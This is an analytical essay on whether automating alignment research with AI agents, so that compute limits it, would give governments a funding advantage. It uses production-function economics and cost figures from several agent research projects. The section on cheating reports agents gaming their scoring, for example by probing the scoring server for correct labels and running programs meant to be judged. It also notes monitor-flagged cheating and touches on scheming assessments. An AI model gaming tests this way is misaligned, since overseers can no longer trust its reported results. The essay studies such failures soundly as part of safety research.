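# Compute-limited safety research and the funding advantage of governments

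## The argument that a compute limit would favour governments

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as intended, including when people cannot easily supervise them. Much of it is experimental. For example, a researcher might train a small model to deceive its users, try out ways of removing that behaviour, and check whether the best one also works on a larger model. Other researchers prove theorems about training methods or write tests for dangerous behaviour.

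AI agents, meaning language models that can plan, write code and run it over many steps, now do part of this work. In automated alignment research, agents propose ideas, run experiments or write proofs, while people set the goals and check the results. If the agents became good enough, a funder could buy research by buying computing power, which takes far less time than training a scientist. States can raise more money than anyone else, so governments might have the advantage in research limited by computing power.

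### What automation involves, and what it uses up

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, sketch what a full programme might look like in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). The programme would develop a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of the current agent would work with human researchers to align its successor. Together they would produce an overall safety assessment, estimating the probability that the successor is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the developers would deploy the successor, which would join the workforce for the next round.

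At first the agents improve scores on alignment tests, generate test environments and monitor other models, while people decide what to study and whether the evidence is sufficient. Later the agents devise their own research approaches and increasingly assemble the safety assessments, leaving people to evaluate, steer and allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare this role to that of a funding body reviewing the results of a grant. They also distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, such as deciding what an experiment implies, where reasonable experts may disagree.

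*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents, built on the model Claude Opus 4.8, that each took one known failure, such as deception or sycophancy, and looked for further training that would reduce it. The best methods worked across ten failures and carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They could also beat the ideas of 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the human ideas did not help. But the humans gave one-shot ideas, so the comparison does not show how a team would do with months to revise. The failures were also ones that researchers already knew how to describe.

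This research uses two kinds of computing power. Inference compute runs the AI models that do the research. Buyers usually get it through an API, a connection to a model on the provider's own machines, and pay by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Experiment compute trains and tests the models under study, and buyers usually get it by renting GPUs, the chips that run most AI. In the deception example, the agent uses inference compute to think up a remedy, while retraining and retesting the small model use experiment compute. A funder may have plenty of one kind and lack the other, because tokens from the best models come from the companies that own them, while GPUs come from many cloud providers.

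### Who pays for safety research

Philanthropies give away private fortunes, mostly as grants to research groups. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the donors who fund research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face, runs on a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. A philanthropy answers to its donors and has no voters or customers to satisfy, but it depends on the donors' wealth, and much of that wealth depends on AI. Stan linked the next wave of giving to the stock-market listings of AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*,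 published after the AI company Anthropic had listed, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are also heavily exposed to the industry.

Frontier labs are the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that develop the most capable AI models. They pay for their own safety researchers and the compute those researchers use, and they answer to investors and customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models such a company as dividing its compute between safety research, serving customers, and capability research, which makes the models more powerful.

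States pay for public research institutes and for grants to universities, nonprofits and firms. They answer to voters, usually by way of a legislature. In July 2026 the White House's senior science adviser faced lawmakers' questions about cuts to research funding even as the government pledged $5 billion for AI in science, as Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. (That money is for using AI in science generally, which is a different thing from making AI safe.)

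In practice, public and private funding mix. The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million with public, philanthropic and industry backers, and OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for it. Some support comes as computing capacity instead of money. The chip maker Nvidia has pledged British safety researchers $250 million worth over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

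### Why scarce experts reward judgment over money

Economists call an input the binding constraint when more of it would raise output most and more of anything else would achieve little. When experts are the binding constraint, a bigger budget helps little, because doubling the grants does not double the number of people who can use them well. The extra money raises salaries or pays for projects that a better-informed funder would have turned down. As *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* puts it, "you can't instantly cause more research to happen by throwing more money at it".

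In such a field, funders succeed by recognising which applicants have sound ideas, or by hearing early that a good team is looking for support. A small funder can do this if it has contacts among researchers, or the technical judgment to tell which research is worth funding and whether its results are sound. A ministry with a hundred times the money can't quickly buy those contacts or that judgment.

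Safety research has not always been limited by a shortage of people. In 2023 *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported that money had become the tighter limit, because a recent grant round had drawn far more promising applications than it could fund. The evidence was mostly word of mouth, and the author did not know whether the change would last. Still, those applicants mainly wanted support for people to do research. Automation would let a funder spend on research labour without having to find many new people to hire, if any.

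### The five premises

The case for a shift towards governments runs as follows.

1. AI agents can do enough of alignment research that experts no longer limit it.
2. Output then grows with spending on compute.
3. The compute that matters can be bought.
4. States can outspend the other funders.
5. States can turn money into compute and well-chosen research in time.

Therefore the advantage in funding alignment research moves to states.

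Premise 1 can be true without agents replacing every expert, as long as the remaining experts can direct and check whatever the agents produce. Whether they can depends heavily on the fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgment is systematically flawed on many of these tasks and that reviewers may find agents' mistakes harder to spot than people's. If each additional batch of agent work takes an expert as long to check as the last, experts remain the limit, and contacts and judgment remain an advantage. The limit may also be neither people nor machines. The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that progress depends on building institutional capacity and that structural barriers are the main obstacle.

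The claim about output (premise 2) is separate, because removing one limit does not guarantee that the next one is compute. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, a post by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a way to test this. Funder and researchers would agree in advance on a "scaling condition", such as a graph of a reasonable proxy for safety against money spent on an automated research process. If the proxy kept rising with spending, the grants would grow. In the post's example, the first grant is $5 million, of which $3 million is for compute, and the third is $108 million, of which $100 million is for scaling up the process. The rest of the budget, mainly salaries and overhead, rises fourfold, from $2 million to $8 million. If premise 2 held, spending across the field would look roughly like this. The post concedes that researchers might improve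 the proxy without improving safety itself.

The premise that compute limits safety research could also be wrong. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) re-ran eight machine-learning research tasks with the coding agent Codex on much faster GPUs and found no consistent gain. The average review score fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper attributes the result to the agent's weak experiment design. The test varied only the compute available for experiments, so it doesn't show whether more agents, or agents with longer to think, would have done better.

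Premise 3 requires that buyers outside the labs can get both sorts of compute, GPUs and access to frontier models. GPUs are the simpler problem, and more money would plainly help. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, gives researchers free time on the 80 A100 chips in its *Compute Cluster* because, it says, the expense and difficulty of running large models keep many researchers outside industry from doing advanced safety work. Access to the most capable models, including those not on general sale, is harder to get because a lab can refuse to sell it at any price. OpenAI describes the labs as uniquely placed to do research that needs frontier models and large amounts of compute. If outsiders cannot buy the compute they need, a compute limit favours the labs, however much money a government can raise.

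Premise 4 depends on how much a state would actually spend on alignment research compared with a lab or a group of donors. People often take the premise for granted because states have great fiscal capacity, the ability to raise money by taxing and borrowing. But a legislature has to vote the money, so the premise holds only if the state is willing to fund the research as well as able to.

The last premise requires a government to turn an appropriation into working machines and model access, and then to turn those into useful research, before the work is needed. The first step depends on procurement, the rules and steps by which a public body buys goods and services, and the second depends on technical judgment. According to *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, some researchers and forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of six to twelve months. The paper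 rejects the reasoning behind that forecast. If the forecast were nevertheless right, a government that took a year to sign a contract could miss the period altogether, and the advantage would go to whoever already had compute.

### The most money and the best extra dollar

A funder's "advantage" here can mean either that it produces the most research in total or that it gets the most research from one more dollar, which economists call the marginal return.

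Suppose the field can put $200 million of compute a year to good use and that anything beyond this achieves almost nothing. A philanthropy with $200 million and a state with $20 billion would then buy about the same amount of research, and nearly all of the state's money would be idle. Now suppose instead that good uses run to $20 billion, with steady returns all the way. The state would buy a hundred times as much as the philanthropy, although no single dollar of its money did more. It could waste half its budget and still be far ahead. (The figures are invented.)

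The five premises support a claim about totals, but they do not show that a state spends an extra dollar better than anyone else. The biggest funder may well spend it worst, because it has already paid for the best projects. For a lab, additional safety research also displaces other uses of compute. In Gan's model, the compute has to come from either customers or capability research, and which sacrifice is smaller depends on how much customers stand to gain when the capability work is finished. Outside funders do not face this choice, but they do have to pay the market price.

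### Why private funders may pay for too little

States also have an older reason to fund this work, one that does not depend on automation. A public good is something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person can use without leaving less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. They argue that markets may provide too little AI safety for the same reason they provide too little of those. A company bears the whole cost of its safety measures and captures only part of the benefit.

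In a hypothetical case, a method costs $10 million to develop and prevents $100 million of expected harm, but only $5 million of that harm would have fallen on the company that develops it. Society would gain far more than the method costs, but the company would lose $5 million by paying for it. Each company can also hope that a rival will pay for the method and publish it, which is the free-rider problem.

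Safety research is only partly a public good. A method that makes a chatbot more dependable helps to sell it, so a lab has reason to fund the research and can keep the results secret. Blomquist and colleagues add that some safety measures also advance capabilities, which gives governments a motive to restrict what they share. Underfunding is likely to be worst in research that benefits everyone but isn't tied to a product. Delaney and Guest, in *AI Companies’ Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, want governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), which came from an international meeting of AI scientists, calls more broadly for faster investment in safety research to keep pace with commercially driven growth in AI capabilities.

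Philanthropy can cover some of the shortfall, since donors give without expecting to capture the benefit. Within a country, taxation can cover more, because residents cannot opt out. Between countries the free-rider problem returns, because any government can wait for another to pay. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that some states may still form what the economist Mancur Olson called a privileged group, whose members have enough resources and enough to gain that they provide a public good whatever others contribute. They also warn that great powers acting alone could intensify a race, which would undo some of the benefit. A state outside such a group might be able to outspend every lab and donor but still prefer to wait for someone else's results.

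## What it means for compute, not talent, to limit research

The case for governments starts from the claims that a shortage of experts will stop limiting research and that output will then grow with spending on compute. Economists have a standard way to model such claims, and several have recently applied it to research at AI companies. Their estimates differ widely, largely because they disagree about what should count as compute.

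### When an input is binding

The elasticity of output with respect to an input is the percentage change in output when that input rises by 1 percent and everything else stays the same. Compute is the binding constraint on a research team when the elasticity for compute is close to one and the elasticities for all other inputs are close to zero. If 1 percent more GPU time gave a team 0.9 percent more results, while 1 percent more staff time gave only 0.1 percent more, the team would be limited by compute.

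Whether compute limits a team's research depends on the team's current mix of staff and compute. If the same team had ten times as many GPUs, the machines might sit idle while the staff worked out what to run on them, and staff would then limit the research. A large enough purchase of compute can therefore end a compute limit, which is a problem for funders who hope to spend much more on it.

### The production function

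A production function gives the output that a set of inputs yields. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a common type with a constant elasticity of substitution. With ^ marking a power, it reads:

R = [γC^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- R is research output over some period.
- C is the compute available for research.
- L is labour, meaning skilled thinking by people or, later, by AI agents.
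- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of compute relative to labour.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily compute and labour replace each other.
- ρ (rho) is shorthand for an expression in σ.

When σ is very large, the two inputs are near-perfect substitutes and the formula approaches a weighted sum, γC + (1 − γ)L. A team that lost half its staff could make up the loss by buying compute. When σ is zero, the inputs are strict complements and output is limited by whichever is scarcer. For example, a haulage firm with ten drivers gains nothing from an eleventh lorry.

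The table shows how output changes when a funder adds compute but no labour. Output starts at 1, and compute and labour have equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Ten times the compute | A hundred times the compute | Unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 5.5 | 50.5 | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no ceiling |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

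If σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is above 1, spending more on compute always buys more research, but if it is below 1, the amount of labour sets a ceiling on output. A funder near that ceiling gets almost nothing from spending another billion on compute.

Most of the literature covers the opposite case, in which compute stays fixed and AI supplies more and more labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that research could then go at most about six times faster, if the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7, an estimate from American manufacturing. The formula is symmetrical when labour and compute have equal weights, so the same ceiling applies to a funder who adds compute to a fixed group of experts. The estimates that Forethought reports for the wider economy give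 ceilings from 2 to about 100 times.

Forethought doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, and long-run estimates tend to show easier substitution, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit what they have most of. A research group with few people and a huge cluster could presumably do some of this too. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* also points out that the formula describes a single period, so on its own it leaves out how accumulated ideas can make the same inputs more productive later.

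### What the spending of four labs suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research directly. They gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from company accounts and job postings, compute prices from GPU rental rates, and training compute from estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI. They had no comparable data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

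The method assumes that each lab chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do. If so, σ can be estimated from how labs changed that mix when prices changed. When wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab's compute per employee stays the same if σ = 0, doubles if σ = 1, and rises about sixfold if σ = 2.58.

The baseline model, which measures compute as a plain quantity of calculation, gives an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58. This implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, the labs switched to it so heavily that wages shrank as a share of their research costs.

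In the second model, researchers need experiments close in size to the newest models, and compute matters only because it determines how many of these they can run. Whitfill and Wu count the experiments by dividing a lab's research compute by its training compute, and adjust for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a lab's research compute and its training runs both grow tenfold, it can run no more such experiments. Measured this way, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet labs spent a growing share of their costs on experiments, as buyers do when they have no substitute. The estimate is −0.10. The theory does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the value in the example of the lorries and drivers.

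So the same spending looks like a switch to something cheaper in one model, and like being unable to do without something expensive in the other.

It's hard to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu consider the data for the baseline model somewhat better. But if that model were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and it changed it completely. Assuming a constant ratio of research to training compute especially weakens the second model, because it means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The baseline result is also sensitive to the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated another way. The latter figure is on the other side of the dividing line, though within the margin of error.

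Researchers also disagree about whether they need large experiments at all. Forethought observes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports contrary evidence that the improvements that help large models most are those that take the most compute to find and validate. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill call for controlled tests because they think the existing arguments rest on weaker data than most people realise.

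A rich funder could gain under either estimate. If compute easily replaces labour, a larger budget buys more research even when experts are few. If the two are strict complements, a larger budget buys more research only while people or agents are waiting for experiments to run, which is a problem for a rich funder with too few experts.

### Several kinds of compute, and other bottlenecks

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) splits the broad categories of "compute" and "labour" into more specific inputs and shows where each contributes to making AI more capable. Human labour, experiment compute and inference compute all go into finding better algorithms. Data and training compute then help turn those algorithms into more capable models. Any of these five inputs could become the bottleneck if the others cannot replace it.

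Inference compute is the bottleneck when AI agents are good enough to do the research but the lab can't run enough of them. Experiment compute is the bottleneck when agents have plenty of ideas but lack the compute to test them. Human labour could become a bottleneck if agents handle only part of the research, for instance because they lack "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Buying more inference compute would then help less and less.

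Cunningham and colleagues point out that spending can show which input matters most. If a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs, and returns to scale are constant, each input's share of the budget equals its elasticity. A lab that rationally spent 60 percent of its research budget on experiments would then get about 0.6 percent more research from 1 percent more experiments. According to an estimate they cite, experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs took 10 percent. These are shares of compute, so they exclude salaries. The researchers found no data on the share of research spending that goes to inference. That share is probably changing fast, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

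They also call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive, although the two are among the paper's nine authors. The best replacement would be an experiment that randomly assigned teams different amounts of labour and compute, but it would be expensive. A cheap alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. If doubling compute alone would achieve nearly as much as doubling both, compute is the binding constraint.

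### Tasks that only people can do

Agents blur the line between the two inputs, because inference compute buys labour. Whitfill and Wu model this by adding the number of agents that a lab can run to its number of human researchers. If an agent could do everything that a researcher does, a funder could buy both inputs. Doubling the budget would double the research effort, however few experts there were. (Progress might still less than double, since teams working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.)

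Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption that agents can do everything. Research in this model consists of many tasks, and agents can do some of them. People must do the rest. The tasks are complements, so a project with brilliant code and badly chosen questions gets stuck on the questions. However much compute the lab adds, research output cannot exceed

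L / h^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is now the number of human researchers, h is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ measures how well good work on one task makes up for poor work on another.

If people must do a tenth of the tasks in a field, and one task cannot make up for another at all (σ = 0), the ceiling on output is ten times what the researchers could produce without agents, because they can put all their time into that tenth and leave the rest to machines. At σ = 0.61, the value that Tadepalli borrows from an economic model of automation, the ceiling is about 370 times. Depending on σ, which nobody has measured well, the small share of tasks left to people may hardly matter, or it may soon limit what a large budget can add.

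The human share also shrinks as agents improve. Tadepalli ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length. On software and research tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, each doubling of that length automates about 60 percent of the work still left to people. At σ = 0.61, each such doubling raises the ceiling roughly tenfold.

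But getting near the ceiling takes a great many agents, and "compute" in this model means only inference compute. The model leaves out experiment compute, as Tadepalli acknowledges. A lab could be far below the ceiling and still gain nothing from more agents because it has no GPUs to test their ideas.

### What carries over to alignment

All three papers are about making AI more capable, and none includes estimates for alignment research. The logic of complements and ceilings also applies to alignment research, because it holds for any work that needs several inputs at once, but there is less reason to trust the numbers there.

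In capability research, people can usually tell whether an idea worked, because the new model scores higher on a test or needs less compute to reach the same score. Alignment research has some tasks like this, but also many of the fuzzy ones that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Some fuzzy tasks are short. An expert might need an hour to decide whether a model gave an honest answer or merely learned to pass an honesty test, and an agent that can complete a week-long software task may not do this reliably. If so, ranking tasks by length would overstate how quickly the share of work that needs humans shrinks, and the ceiling on alignment research would rise more slowly than the ceiling on capability research.

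The need for large experiments may differ too. Some alignment methods carry over from small models to larger ones, as the best remedies from the Claude Opus 4.8 agents did. Where this holds, experiments need little compute, and experts are more likely than compute to be scarce. Methods may not carry over for behaviours that appear only in the most capable models, such as hiding a goal from a skilled evaluator. Researchers who study these behaviours need near-frontier experiments, so the near-zero estimate is more relevant to them. In theoretical work, agents that search for proofs use a lot of compute for inference but hardly any for experiments.

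The Whitfill and Wu method would also work poorly on alignment teams outside the labs. It relies on companies choosing the cheapest mix of inputs, whereas a grant often comes with separate fixed sums for salaries and compute. The three questions for research managers would be easy to use with these teams, and a foundation or ministry could put them to the teams' leaders before deciding what to buy.

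### How much compute one expert can direct

Let k, or compute per researcher, be the yearly spending on compute that one expert can usefully direct and check. In a field with N experts, a funder can then usefully spend up to N × k a year on compute.

With 50 experts and a k of $2 million, the field can absorb $100 million. A funder with $1 billion would get no more research than one with $100 million, because nobody would have time to direct or check what the other $900 million bought. If k rose to $5 million, the field could use $250 million. The whole billion would be useful only once k reached $20 million. (The figures are invented. Real values differ between kinds of research and change as agents improve.)

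This treats experts and compute as strict complements. In practice, money beyond N × k might achieve a little, for example by letting agents repeat an experiment that nobody had planned to repeat. Training or hiring more experts also helps, since each new expert can use another $2 million of compute, but hiring one from another alignment group gains nothing for the field as a whole.

The quantity k is the number of results that an expert can check in a year multiplied by the cost of the compute for each result. An expert who checks 200 results at $10,000 each has a k of $2 million. If better tools, such as agents that find errors in other agents' work, let the same expert check 2,000 results, k rises to $20 million and the field produces ten times as much research.

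It can also reach $20 million without faster checking, if each result costs $100,000 because researchers have moved from small models to near-frontier ones. The field can then use a billion-dollar budget, but it still produces only 10,000 results a year. Whether these results are worth ten times the price depends on how poorly the small experiments predicted the behaviour of large models.

Cheaper compute would weaken the advantage of a large budget, at least until researchers responded with larger experiments, as they probably would. If GPU prices halved and nothing else changed, k would fall from $2 million to $1 million, and the field would do the same research for $50 million.

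### Too little money, too few chips, or no permission

Even when experts have time to spare, "limited by compute" can mean three different things, and they favour different funders.

A team may be short of compute simply because it lacks money. The chips and models it needs are on sale, and it could use more of them, but its grant has run out. With more money, it could buy more compute at the going price. The argument for governments assumes this situation, which directly favours whoever has the largest budget.

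There may also be too few chips. If providers have already rented out everything they own, more money mainly pushes up the price. Suppose funders spend $100 million on a fixed supply of 50 million GPU-hours for safety research, at $2 an hour. If a government adds another $100 million and the price rises to $4, the research still gets 50 million hours. The government gets 25 million of them, and the earlier funders' share falls from 50 million to 25 million. The government can increase the total by outbidding buyers outside safety research, or by paying for new data centres and waiting for them to be built. A large budget helps with both, but each dollar buys less compute than before, or buys it later.

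In the third situation, the team has money and chips but no permission to use the best models. A lab may keep a model for its own staff, or let outsiders use it only through an interface that hides its inner workings. More money doesn't help unless the lab is willing to sell access. Governments may be able to get access in other ways, such as through a law or an agreement with the lab, but these depend on authority and bargaining power. A small state with a good agreement could get more access than a large one with a bigger budget.

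## How much compute automated alignment work can use today

During 2026 several groups had AI agents do alignment research and published the costs. Their results are evidence on the first two premises, that agents can do enough of the work and that output then grows with spending on compute. The costs also allow rough estimates of k, the yearly compute spending that one expert can usefully direct and check.

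### Nine agents and a weak teacher

In April, researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme published an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and researchers study a small version of this problem by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. Some of those labels are wrong, and the task is to keep the strong model from learning the weak model's mistakes.

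Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

Share recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

- W is the weak model's accuracy.
- S is the strong model's accuracy after it learns from the weak model.
- C is the strong model's accuracy after it learns from correct labels.

As a hypothetical example, if the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and correct labels would bring the strong model to 80 percent, a method that brings it to 70 percent scores 0.5. The models in the experiment were small, and each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

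Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Then nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the same problem. Each had an isolated workspace but could read the others' findings on a shared forum, copy their code, and send predictions to a server for scoring. After five days and 800 agent-hours in total, they reached 0.97. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

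One of the best methods scored 0.93. It searched the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones, then gave more weight to training examples where that pattern matched the weak model's label.

The agents worked about seven times as many hours as the humans, and the humans only adapted known methods. The total cost was probably similar for both. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, two people working seven eight-hour days would cost $16,800.

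The agents also needed little direction. They made faster progress when each started from a different vague suggestion, such as trying tools that examine a model's internals. Without these suggestions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. Giving them a detailed workflow made their results worse. In this case a person could direct nine agents with a few sentences, but a funder who added another ninety might have paid for a lot of repetition.

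### Cheating and a failed transfer

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On mathematics questions, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right and did not use the weak model. On a coding task, where the strong model had to predict whether a program was correct, an agent ran the program. Others obtained correct labels from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose.

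The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and patched the environment, but the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions worked only when the limit was very tight, around ten across hundreds of hours of work.

Because of this, people have to read the methods as well as the scores. Reading them was still quick in April. Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than coming up with them would have. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for outcomes, because the agents may then produce methods that work for reasons nobody can follow.

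Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that some of the results carried over to new problems. The agents' best method scored 0.94 on a different mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

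A single attempt with one method is weak evidence that the approach fails on large models, and the researchers suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences caused the failure. But a funder who judged the project by its score of 0.97 would have overestimated what the $18,000 bought. Anthropic also says that it chose the problem because it was unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems have no single objective measure of success.

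### Ten failures that already had tests

In August, Anthropic followed this with the study of ten known failures, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each method they proposed was used to train a model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five safety tests and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The researchers then checked whether the improvement was real using a further test that the agents had never seen.

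The 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents because the humans had no chance to revise, and because each agent result is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of the lead is luck. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, though a second attempt might have fixed that. The paper adds that researchers at frontier labs might have had better ideas, with more time and resources to develop them.

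It puts the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The $4 covers only inference through the API, whereas the $22 in April also included training models, so the lower figure does not show that the price fell. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would use $960 of inference, less than the $1,200 it would cost for a human researcher to spend eight hours on one idea.

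The August study also gave better evidence than the April trial that agents' work can be useful on a large commercial model. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the best scored 65 percent on an automated alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

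The researchers had to do a good deal of work before the agents could start. For each candidate test, they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses to check that it measured the right behaviour. They also needed several tests per failure, because agents that optimised for only one test did not find a fix that worked elsewhere.

The automatic checks had gaps too. The check on general abilities could detect only a fall of about 11 to 13 points. On the test of following instructions, the chosen methods lowered the score for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each fall on its own could have been chance, so the program passed them all. Ten out of ten looks less like chance, and it takes someone reading the results together to notice. (Another monitor flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.)

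### A week of machine-checked mathematics

Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines theory with automated research, has spent money on agents much faster. In October it published a formalization (a proof written in a language that a computer can check) of the resolution of singularities. This theorem lets mathematicians replace a shape that has sharp points or crosses itself with a smooth one. Resolution wants to use the theorem to study how the geometry of the training process affects what a model does in new situations.

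In the newsletter *Import AI 478*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) describes how one researcher directed the project. The researcher and the agents first wrote two plans, a readable summary and a 112-page version that broke the proof into small steps and closely followed the published literature. A coordinating agent then launched other agents to work out the mathematics, write the code and check that the project was on track.

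The work took about a week. The agents produced about 600,000 lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. They read about 100 billion tokens, most of them cached repeats, and wrote about 300 million. The tokens cost an estimated $135,000.

Nobody has to read those lines to trust the proof, because a small program inside Lean checks every step against a few logical rules. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that ran to about 17 million lines. The next day, the nonprofit that develops Lean said it had checked the code and had full confidence in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. When checking takes so little effort, k depends mainly on how quickly an expert can find theorems worth proving and plan the work.

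Lean can't check whether the statement it has verified is the one that matters. A famous theorem at least has a standard version to compare that statement with. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a program that made this comparison for another large proof. A new theorem about AI training may have no standard version, and its assumptions may not hold for real models. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the nonprofit's founders expect to prove guarantees only under simplifying assumptions, and say that even a formal proof will need experiments to back it up. People have to decide how much such a proof implies about an actual AI system.

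### From single projects to yearly spending

The simplest way to estimate k is to suppose that one expert directs each project and keeps it going all year. Nine agents at $22 an hour each, running day and night, would cost about $1.7 million a year. Resolution's $135,000 a week would come to about $7 million.

Other formalizations have cost far less. *Clawristotle*, a public collection of semi-autonomous mathematics projects, lists one that cost about $6,300 over 10 days and another about $15,000 over 35 days.

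| Project | Reported cost | Yearly rate if it never stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision, nine agents | $22 per agent-hour | $1.7 million |
| One known failure, five agents | $4 per agent-hour, excluding GPUs | $175,000 |
| Resolution's formalization | $135,000 in about a week | $7 million |
| *Clawristotle*, shorter project | $6,300 in 10 days | $230,000 |
| *Clawristotle*, longer project | $15,000 in 35 days | $160,000 |

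Resolution hopes to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. If each spent $7 million a year on compute, the total would be $280–560 million a year. Even if that rate is right, this is an upper estimate, because some staff will be engineers and administrators who don't direct agents.

But one successful week is poor evidence of what a researcher can do over a whole year. The researcher had a plan to follow, the theorem had a published proof, and the agents used skills that Resolution had extracted from earlier attempts. For each new project, someone has to find another theorem that is useful for alignment and ready to formalize. If the researcher can run only one such project every four weeks, k falls from $7 million to about $1.8 million. It falls further if the best candidates run out.

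The April estimate has a similar weakness, since it assumes that one person can direct and check all nine agents. The post has five authors, and if the work needed all of them full-time, k would be about $350,000.

A token bill also measures what agents used, which may be more than they needed. Resolution spent at least 30 times as much per day as either *Clawristotle* project. Its proof was much longer, but the length doesn't show whether the extra money was well spent.

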